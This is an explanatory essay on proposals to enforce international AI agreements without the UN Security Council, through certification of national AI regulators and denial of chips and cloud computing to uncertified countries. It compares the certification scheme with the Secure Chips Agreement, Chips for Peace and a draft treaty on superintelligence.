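# Certifying National AI Regulation and Denying Chips to Uncertified Countries: Treaty Enforcement Without the Security Council

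## What enforcement problem are these proposals meant to solve?

Jurisdictional certification is a proposed way of enforcing an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). An international body would examine each country's laws and regulators and certify the countries that meet an agreed safety standard. Countries in the agreement would refuse to import products made with an uncertified country's AI, and would refuse to sell that country the computer chips that the most capable AI systems depend on. Each would do this under its own law, without an order from the United Nations. Researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies set out the idea in 2023, but it has not yet been put into practice.

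Trade restrictions of this kind are weaker than the measures available to the UN Security Council. The Council, a body of fifteen countries responsible for peace and security, can order all UN members to cut a country off economically and can send armed forces against it. The proposals rely on weaker measures because of how the Council votes.

### From the inspector's report to the Council

Treaties on dangerous technology tend to have a technical agency check whether a country has kept its promises and leave the UN Security Council to decide what to do if it hasn't. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member countries. The Board calls on the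 offender to put things right "forthwith" and reports the breach to all members, to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council. The report to the Security Council is known as a Security Council referral.

The agency's own penalties are small. The Board can suspend nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the member countries can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. A government that has built its own enrichment plants has little to lose from these penalties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has similarly limited powers. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its members can restrict a violator's rights under the treaty and recommend joint measures to one another, and they must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

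A referral does not oblige the Security Council to act. The IAEA's referral of Iran in 2006 led to sanctions, but a second referral, in September 2026, will probably lead to no action because Russia and China oppose it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### What the Council can order, and who can stop it

The Council's powers come from the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows it to call for measures short of force, such as halting some or all economic relations, cutting transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic ties. If it considers such measures inadequate, it may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42.

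These powers are unusual because Article 25 commits all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. A binding sanctions resolution therefore binds the target's friends and trading partners as well as its enemies. Some of them will violate the sanctions, but they can't claim they never agreed to follow the Council's decisions.

Under Article 27, a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, but its vote against defeats the resolution however many others support it. This veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to adjourn a meeting.

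The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes. Sanctions and force fall under a different chapter, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

No one can overrule a Security Council veto. The General Assembly, where every country has one vote, can only make recommendations on matters of peace and security. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of each veto to debate it, but the debate does not overturn the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

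### Syria in 2017

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of its declared stockpile, but chemical attacks continued. *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson 2020) describes the fact-finding mission that the OPCW began in 2014, which had authority to determine whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously, with Russia's support, to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the perpetrators.

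The first attempt to punish anyone failed on 28 February 2017, when Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution. Nine members had voted in favour, the minimum required, according to UN News' *Russia, China block Security Council action on use of chemical weapons* (2017). The draft would have banned countries from supplying helicopters to the Syrian government and imposed travel bans and asset freezes on military and government officers, as DW's *Russia vetoes UN sanctions on Syria* (2017) reported. Russia said it vetoed the draft because there was not enough proof.

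Five weeks later the nerve agent sarin killed around 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators judged the town too dangerous to visit, so they relied on more than 30 witness interviews, 2,247 photographs, 1,284 video files and 639 documents, in an inquiry that also covered a mustard gas attack by the Islamic State group. They considered eight scenarios for Khan Shaykhun, including that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government. Their head, Edmond Mulet, explained their reasoning to the Council on 7 November, in a briefing covered by UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). An aerial bomb had most likely made the crater, Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity, and the sarin had very likely come from the same precursor chemical as Syria's original stockpile. Mulet's team could not identify the type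 of plane or say for certain which base it had left, but they were confident that Syria was responsible. Mulet said the next steps were up to the Council.

By then Russia had already acted against the investigation itself, whose mandate was due to expire on 17 November. On 24 October, two days before the report appeared, the Council considered renewing the mandate for a year. Russia proposed adjourning until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The motion was procedural, so Russia could not force it through, and it lost by four votes to eight. Russia then vetoed the renewal. The meeting record, the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, shows that some supporters of the renewal sympathised with parts of the Russian case. Ethiopia voted in favour but said it could not overlook Russia's concerns, and Egypt, also in favour,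 wanted better methods and visits to the sites.

The complaint about timing no longer applied once the report was out, but Russia continued to use its veto. It now rejected the findings and demanded substantial changes to the procedure. On 16 November it blocked another one-year renewal, the tenth time it had stopped Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. A rival text that Russia supported won only four votes, according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. Japan then proposed a thirty-day extension, but Russia vetoed that too, and the mandate expired the same day, according to UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons*.

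| Date in 2017 | Draft resolution | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sanctions over chemical weapons | 9 | Russia, China, Bolivia |
| 24 October | One more year for the investigation | 11 | Russia, Bolivia |
| 16 November | One more year for the investigation | 11 | Russia, Bolivia |
| 17 November | Thirty more days for the investigation | 12 | Russia, Bolivia |

Vetoes blocked the sanctions in February and ended the investigation in November. The investigation was vulnerable partly because the Council had created it and had to keep renewing it. In 2018, the OPCW's members addressed this by voting, with a two-thirds majority, to set up their own team to identify perpetrators. Masterson writes that in April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The members had no comparable way to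 replace the sanctions, because under their treaty they can recommend collective measures but not require them.

### Penalties without a Council vote

An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would be even harder to enforce. Syria needed a permanent member to veto action against it, whereas the United States and China, which lead the world in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), could each use their own veto. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) add in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the permanent members' interests diverge more on AI regulation than on atomic power or aviation.

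The alternative would work without the Security Council. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each member country would write the consequences into its own trade law. Reports of a country's failings would go to customs officers and licensing offices, which already have the authority to act on them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest similar incentives, such as refusing AI imports from uncertified countries or making access to computing power depend on participation.

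Computing power matters here because AI developers need so much of it. An advanced AI chip is a processor built to carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. Developers use thousands of these chips, housed in warehouses called data centres. They can also rent time on someone else's chips over the internet, which is known as cloud computing, so a developer in an uncertified country could use restricted chips without importing any. A refusal to sell chips (chip denial) can therefore be evaded unless the same countries also refuse to rent them out (cloud denial).

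The first of these relies on an ordinary legal instrument, the export control, which is a national law that forbids selling listed goods, software or services abroad or requires a licence to do so. Ho and colleagues note that by 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using such laws to keep certain AI chips and chip-making machines from China. These countries did not need the Security Council's permission.

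Regulators also need a way to decide which AI projects are large enough to matter. The common measure is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. Each is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. (People use nearly the same abbreviation for a chip's speed, in operations per second.) Trager and colleagues give 10^24 FLOP as an example of a threshold above which a developer would need a licence, and 1,000 data-centre chips as an example for the owners of computing facilities. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10^24, while a thousand of them, running perfectly, would need less than twelve days.

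Any such compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^23 two years later, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

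These schemes avoid a Security Council veto because they do not ask the Council for anything, but that does not guarantee that no state can block enforcement. No country has a veto on the OPCW's Executive Council, the smaller body that handles compliance between meetings of the full membership. Yet according to Hart's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, that body was as deadlocked over Syria's responsibility throughout 2017 as the Security Council was.

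A certifying body could deadlock in the same way, or worse, depending on its voting rules. Trager and colleagues note that powerful countries may stay out unless they get extra influence. Ways to provide it, they say, include weighted votes, permanent board seats and decision by consensus. Under strict consensus, every member has something close to a veto over whether a country loses its certificate.

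Even after a clear decision, the penalty's reach depends on who applies it. A Security Council order binds every UN member, while an export law binds only the people and firms subject to the country that passed it. Chip production and cloud services are concentrated in a few countries, so one major supplier country that declines to enforce the penalty can undo much of the others' efforts. A target country with its own chip industry and a large home market may also decide that it can do without certification.

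## How would an International AI Organization certify countries?

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would assess governments by checking whether each country's regulator had the legal powers to license companies and approve AI models, and whether it used them. The regulator would still do the licensing and approving itself. Trager and colleagues, a group of twelve including two Microsoft employees, borrowed this arrangement from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies already audit countries. The name predates their proposal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) recall that a preliminary version of their paper suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would host discussions and set standards.

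A handful of countries could set up the International AI Organization (IAIO). Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, imagine "just a few major players" agreeing on standards and then using their trade policies to bring in others. They would not need a treaty because the IAIO would have no power over anybody. Its certificates would matter only because member countries' trade laws referred to them. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, counts not needing a treaty among the plan's advantages.

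### The standards

The IAIO would first work with national regulators to write minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulators themselves. Because the standards are minimums, countries could still differ on issues such as privacy. Trager and colleagues expect governments to agree most easily on threats to public safety, and would let each government choose how to meet the standards through its own laws.

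To show what a standard might contain, they sketch three kinds of licence that a certified country's law would have to require.

| Who needs the licence | Example threshold (2023) | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a frontier model, for each model | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; protect the model against copying |
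| Company that trains large models | An amount of computing, with no figure given | Show that its systems are secure; document that it followed the rules on earlier models |
| Data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for every chip bought; refuse unlicensed companies and projects; report customers who train frontier models |

The licences reinforce one another, because a developer who hid a training run from the regulator would still need a data centre to run it, and a data centre that didn't report the run would risk its own licence. A developer might try to split the work among several small data centres, each below the threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the distance between chips and the speed of the links between them, and use the data centres' reports to spot split projects.

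Both figures are examples from 2023, and the FLOP threshold already looks low beside more recent law. California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times that threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Californian line to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By its estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had crossed that line by the end of July 2026. If the IAIO adopted 10^26, France and Canada would have no home-grown developer that needed the first licence.

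It isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. It has to rise to catch only the leading models as they use more computing power, but fall to catch all models above a fixed level of danger as algorithms improve. Trager and colleagues want licences for systems that could threaten public safety, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as it fell, it would cover more companies, and small regulators would struggle to keep up.

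### The audit

IAIO auditors would check whether a country had written the standards into its law, and then whether it could reliably enforce them. Enforcement is harder to check. Trager and colleagues suggest judging it by results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses countries' anti-money-laundering systems against eleven defined outcomes. For AI, an auditor might ask whether the regulator knows where the country's large data centres are and who rents them.

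The IAIO could also keep a register of AI chips and their owners, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. Auditors could then check a government's reports against the register. Trager and colleagues treat the register as optional, but without one, auditors would depend heavily on the government they were auditing for basic facts.

Many countries would fail based on their laws alone if the IAIO applied the sample standards today. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

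In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought it likely that national systems of licensing (or a close substitute) and legal liability would emerge "in the coming years". The twenty jurisdictions show that much of the world outside the United States and China would have to pass laws before anyone could audit their enforcement. They don't include those two countries, where the prediction matters most, so they can't show how far it has failed there.

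### From a failed audit to trade restrictions

Members would restrict both imports from and exports to an uncertified country. A member would admit an AI product only if its supply chain ran entirely through certified countries. Trager and colleagues would also have members require that any AI used in *developing* a product come from a certified country. This would bar a car designed with the help of a model from an uncertified country, even though inspecting the car would not reveal that the model had been used.

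Members would refuse to sell uncertified countries AI models, AI products, or the inputs for advanced AI, such as specialised chips. A country would need a certificate to buy these goods, but the certificate would not guarantee a sale, because governments also block exports for their own reasons. Trager and colleagues point to existing groups of countries that coordinate export controls on missile parts, chemicals and other sensitive goods. Members of these groups follow a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

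How firmly this binds members depends on whether they adopt what Harack labels the "Basic" or the "Strong" version. In the basic version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. The strong version adds the mandatory enforcement rule, under which a country must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. A country that kept selling chips to uncertified countries would then fail its own audit and face the same restrictions they do.

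The mandatory rule addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator costs money and damages goodwill, so each country would rather leave it to the others. Under the rule, the punishment is already part of every member's law when a country fails certification. A government that wanted to spare the offender would have to persuade the other members to change the rules, so Trager and colleagues argue that the difficulty of acting together would protect enforcement.

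Trager and colleagues admit that the strong version would be harder to launch, since it asks more of the founders at the start, though they add that politicians might find it easier to defend at home as a serious attempt at the problem. It could also break down more suddenly. If a large market left the IAIO, every remaining member's law would require it to cut AI trade with that market. Members with the most to lose might then leave as well, and each departure would give the rest more reason to follow. Trager and colleagues warn that such a cascade might shrink the agreement to the basic version, "if it survived at all".

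The mandatory rule also leaves one political decision to the IAIO, which still has to decide whether a member's restrictions are so weak that it should lose its certificate. Ruling against a member will be awkward when it is rich or well connected.

### An invented example

Velland, an imaginary country, has one data centre with 5,000 advanced chips and no law on licensing AI. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without interruption, the centre could carry out 10^24 operations in 2.3 days and 10^26 in about 230 days.

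The IAIO's auditors find that the centre has five times the sample limit of 1,000 chips. Its operator keeps no record of what customers do with the chips and is not required to. Velland's digital ministry cannot stop a training run. The country's law therefore fails the certification standard, and the auditors have no enforcement to examine.

The IAIO only publishes its finding, but trade law in the member countries already refers to its list. Export licensing offices turn down Velland's order for another 3,000 chips. Regulators bar medical-imaging software that a Velland company trained in the data centre. The company tries to rent chips abroad instead, but licensed data centres in the member countries may not serve unlicensed AI developers, and Velland has no regulator that could license it. The data-centre licence would therefore have some of the effect of cloud denial.

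Velland can keep using the 5,000 chips it already owns, and a developer there could still train a large model on them. The restrictions put pressure on Velland first through lost foreign customers, and later by preventing it from buying chips to expand or replace old ones.

Velland's parliament eventually passes a licensing law. Under the mandatory enforcement rule, Velland must also restrict its own AI trade with uncertified countries, including a neighbour that buys its software. The ministry has no engineers to check training runs, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the data centre on its behalf. Velland's courts keep the power to fine the operator. At the second audit, the ministry produces a full count of the chips, a list of customers and the file on a developer it refused to license. The IAIO certifies Velland, and the members' restrictions on Velland end because the members' laws tie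 those restrictions to certification.

Much of the timing in this story is guesswork, because Trager and colleagues do not specify how long a failing country would have before the restrictions began or how soon it could ask for another audit. They also do not say whether a country that nearly met the standard would face a lighter penalty than one that ignored it.

### Could the IAIO grade countries in tiers?

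A scale with several grades would make it easier to treat a partly reformed country differently from an unreformed one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, uses such a scale for 24 countries. It rates each country on 22 indicators, with a tier for each indicator from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors in 2023, led the work with Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China.

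The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions about facts that an outsider can verify, such as whether a regulator has statutory powers. Assessors record the document that supports each answer. They then check whether the country meets the conditions for tier S, move down to A if it does not, and continue until a tier fits. They do not add up points, so a country cannot make up for a missing regulator with strategy papers. For questions about implementation, they require a record of action, and passing a law does not count.

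The indicator closest to the sample standards covers control over the deployment of AI systems, including licensing. Before its reforms, Velland would be in tier D. Its new law, which requires licenses and allows authorities to suspend systems, would lift it to C. It would reach B if a Velland company also published safety tests for one of its systems. It would reach A only if the authorities had actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Only five of the 24 countries are in tier S or A on this indicator.

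The condition for tier A is a good test of whether a government is willing to use its powers, but it would be a poor requirement for a certificate. If every company in Velland obeyed the law, the regulator would have nothing to suspend and the country would stay at B. Requiring tier A would therefore give regulators a reason to suspend something without good cause, but if the IAIO accepted B, it might certify a law that nobody had ever tried to enforce. Auditors could avoid this problem if they had access to the regulator's inspection files, which would show whether it had checked companies properly and found them compliant.

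The World Internet Conference assessors had no such access. They worked from public information, and a "no" in their tables means they found no evidence in the sources they searched. They also give no overall grade for a country, and none of their 130 questions covers the size of data centres or the number of chips. The IAIO could use their method as a model for auditing published law and recorded enforcement. It would have to add questions about computing power, arrange confidential access and decide which grade counts as a pass.

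### Why national regulators would deal with the companies

An agency modelled more closely on the IAEA would send its own inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a five-phase path to such an agency, ending with a trial of data-centre audits and inspections. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave inspection to national regulators, mainly because they fear leaks.

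Some safety tests require access to a model's internal workings and to the methods its developer used in training. International inspectors who learned these things could pass them on to a rival government or company, and hackers could steal whatever the inspectors stored. Countries with less advanced nuclear industries are believed to have picked up technical secrets through the IAEA in this way. The United States and China would be unlikely to open their leading AI companies to a staff that included each other's citizens. If each government inspects its own companies, the secrets mostly stay within that country.

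Some sensitive information could still leak through the standards. If a company discovered a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power, the IAIO ought to lower its FLOP threshold, but to explain why, the company's government would have to reveal that the method exists. Trager and colleagues note that regulators can estimate efficiency from how much computing power a model used and how well it scores on tests, without seeing the algorithm, but this requires someone to share those numbers.

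Trager and colleagues also suggest copying the IAEA, which began to consider intelligence from national governments after the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency had staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited the material to a few people, and let governments brief the director general in private. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though other countries would then have less reason to believe it. They expect such measures to reduce the problem but doubt they would solve it.

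Smaller and poorer countries may not be able to afford a specialist regulator at all. The IAIO would offer them monitoring as a service. At a government's request, its staff would inspect local companies and report what they found, and the government would impose any penalties. The country would save the cost of building and updating its own technical agency, and foreign customers might trust the results more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's work to the inspection of lifts, where a sign saying that the owner had inspected the lift would carry less weight than one from an outside inspector.

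The service would send international inspectors mainly to countries without frontier developers, where there is less to steal. Trager and colleagues also consider letting members require IAIO monitoring of a country's companies as a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial, since it would extend one country's rules into another's territory, and it might make the ordinary certificate less valuable.

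National regulation is also consistent with Trager and colleagues' argument against relying on the Security Council. They call referral to it "highly politicized" and too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. They add that IAEA inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty check only the countries without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would also need to check the leading powers.

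The gain in speed depends on who has broken the rules. If a company trains a model without a licence, its national regulator can act at once without involving an international body. If the government has stopped enforcing the law, the IAIO must first audit the government, then reach and publish a decision. That could take many months, or longer if the board is divided.

### Who would run the organisation

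The Security Council's permanent members differ over AI, so Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a United Nations agency. It could instead be an independent non-profit organisation, as their outline of the scheme assumes, or a partnership between governments and private bodies.

The paper's example of an independent organisation is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which runs the internet's domain name system. ICANN has done its technical job well, but governments that want more say over its decisions complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. An IAIO modelled on ICANN could change its standards faster than a UN agency, but it would find it harder to persuade a country to accept the result of a failed audit. That could be a serious handicap, since certificates are all the IAIO has to offer.

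Trager and colleagues again use the IAEA as a model for the board. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule would give the leading AI countries a strong voice, and the membership would change as others caught up. Trager and colleagues want to balance these seats with others for countries outside the frontier, technical experts and civil society. The countries whose regulators matter most would still help run the body that decides whether to certify them.

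### Civilian AI only

The scheme would cover all AI except systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI partly because private companies lead the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion. They also believe governments could regulate civilian AI soon, while arms control would take much longer. They expect civilian safety rules to give governments practice for later agreements and to influence military systems indirectly, since armed forces rely heavily on civilian technology.

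The boundary between civilian and military AI is not entirely clear, because the proposal defines it in one place by who built a system and in another by how people use it. The two tests give different answers when an army buys a model that a company developed for general use. Under the first test, the model is civilian and its developer needs a licence, but under the second, the army's use of it falls outside the scheme.

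Countries could also use the exemption to avoid IAIO oversight. Velland's government might take over its data centre and hand it to the defence ministry, saying the next model was for intelligence work. The same 5,000 chips could then train the same model, and the IAIO's auditors would have no right to ask about it. Other countries could still refuse to sell Velland more chips, but they would have to justify the refusal on national security grounds, without an IAIO finding to support it.

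## How do other proposals tie chips and cloud access to compliance?

Three other proposals would make a country's supply of advanced chips depend on its conduct, and all three borrow from the rules on nuclear material. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed a Secure Chips Agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would combine the denial of chips with rewards for joining. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI and keep AI chips from countries that refused to sign.

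### The nuclear supply rule

The IAEA is backed by a supply agreement, unlike the aviation, shipping and money laundering bodies that inspired the International AI Organization (IAIO). Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members may not export nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to a country that does not comply with IAEA safeguards (the agency's accounting rules and inspections). The supplier countries act on the agency's findings.

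In the AI version, chips take the place of uranium. Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both need a scarce input and a large plant that is hard to hide. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinates nuclear exports, lists goods with both civilian and military uses, and each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making an advanced chip are carried out by one to three companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the scheme.

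Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it probably could not sign a treaty because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they propose doing the same for chips.

The comparison with uranium is weaker in other respects. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so refusing to sell them also hurts hospitals and businesses that threaten nobody. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can also make another, which isn't possible with uranium. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using models that developers have already published. Chip denial mainly limits the training of new models, and O'Keefe would add cybersecurity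 rules to prevent the theft of finished ones.

### Building on export controls

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only if an International AI Agency had found that it met the agency's safety standards. The agency would write the standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. Unlike the IAIO, it would look at individual companies and data centres. Exporters would still decide whether to supply the country as a whole, and Belfield describes the difference between the two schemes as a matter of degree.

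Belfield would build up the agreement in four phases:

1. Chipmakers give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity, and companies report sales to a registry. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start with.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip as it changes hands, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder takes the blame.
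3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. These might include location checks, or a component that slows or stops the chip unless another party keeps sending a signed approval.
4. The exporting countries withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The first three phases would help the United States and its allies enforce the export controls they already have. Only the fourth makes access depend on AI safety. Belfield counts this as an advantage, since governments can tighten their controls now and decide about the agency later. But during the first three phases, a country could not get more chips by regulating AI better. The exporters might be content to stop at phase three, having gained tighter control over their chips without promising anything in return.

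Belfield suggests that in phase three, exporters might also sell chips with deliberately slow connections to one another to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips. The slow connections make it hard to join the chips into a cluster for frontier training.

The restrictions would not affect most of the electronics trade. Belfield and colleagues estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

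Belfield's plan is less developed on cloud computing. It would have cloud companies report large computing jobs to governments, but it describes denying chips to countries mainly in terms of imports. The reports would show that a country was renting chips it could not buy, but would not stop the renting.

Belfield's proposal is also unclear about what a country must do to qualify for access. It mostly makes access depend on compliance with the agency's standards, but phase four refers to countries "not participating" in the agency. A member that breaks the rules would lose its supply of chips under the first test but might keep it under the second.

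### Rewards for joining

*Chips for Peace*, by former OpenAI employee O'Keefe, proposes that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep high-risk AI from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulating, and denying high-risk AI to non-members would stop them from undercutting members with looser rules. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 UN speech, which proposed a similar bargain to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the dangers.

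The safety rules would require members to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would not cover models that had none. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

O'Keefe's export controls would cover more than Belfield's. They would start with chips and chipmaking equipment and could extend to large amounts of cloud computing. They could also cover the weights of high-risk models, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. Non-members might still use high-risk models, but only on terms the members had jointly agreed.

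In return, countries could choose from several kinds of help:

- cheaper access to frontier models
- assistance in adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for running them
- help in building up their own expertise
- cash.

O'Keefe wants the countries likely to receive this help to lead its design. Some people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes delivered less than they promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Funding is also uncertain because arms control bodies have often struggled to get enough money from their members.

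A country might also take the benefits and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe warns that this could defeat the agreement's purpose if the country kept chips or model weights that other members had given it. A company can cut off a foreign government's cloud access to a model in minutes, but chips in that government's own data centre stay there. Donors are therefore safest offering the benefits that leave recipients most dependent on them.

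According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the AI summit in France, called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Infrastructure would give those countries more independence than a subscription would, but it is also what a departing member could most easily misuse.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another, to check that they kept their promises. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A country that did not comply could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

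Expulsion is a crude penalty because it would treat a government that couldn't afford a regulator the same as one that had hidden a dangerous project. It would also end the central organisation's inspections in the country that most needed them. O'Keefe does not set out a lesser penalty or say who would vote on expulsion.

### Chip denial as part of a ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until developers know how to make it safe. They believe it could otherwise cause human extinction.

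Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, whereas Trager and colleagues' sample standards would only require a licence at that level. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Members would also have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to international monitoring.

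A technical agency set up by the treaty would track all sales of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between members, but sales to non-members would face a "presumption of denial", the standard export control term for refusing a sale unless there is a good reason to make an exception. Even a member would need the agreement of both the United States and China to buy chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is stricter because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a country could join, build a chip factory and then leave with a lasting supply.

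Non-members would also need permission to buy many chips used in ordinary electronics, because the draft covers any chip made with a 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, or a more advanced one. The treaty would therefore need a far larger licensing system than the Secure Chips Agreement.

But the draft is more lenient than *Chips for Peace* on cloud computing. Non-members could keep renting chips in member countries, because the monitors there would prevent anyone from using them for a banned training run. Scher and colleagues say members could go further and stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. This would put more pressure on countries to join but add little to safety if the monitoring worked. In the other schemes, members keep training frontier models, so a non-member that rented enough of their chips might be able to do so too.

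Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the main reward for joining is permission to own and make AI chips under supervision. Withdrawal would take twelve months, during which the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. They acknowledge that such a rule is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chip clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

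Velland, the imaginary country with 5,000 advanced chips, would be worse off under this treaty than under the IAIO. If it stayed outside the treaty, members would not accept its right to run those chips unsupervised, since the chips together have about 300 times the computing power that the treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster.

### From a complaint to the use of force

A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If that did not settle the matter, the complaint would go to an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China. The Council could approve an inspection. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

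Both countries would have to agree to each of these steps, and the voting rules do not require either to abstain when it is the one accused. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against an ally, much as any of the five permanent members can veto a Security Council resolution. Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement will work without both countries, and propose that each use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

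The draft's protective actions would let members act even if the Council were deadlocked. These actions include hacking a data centre to sabotage its work, seizing chips and launching military strikes. Any member could take them without first holding a vote if it had credible evidence that a country, inside or outside the treaty, was breaking the limits in order to develop superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should first try milder measures, such as trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

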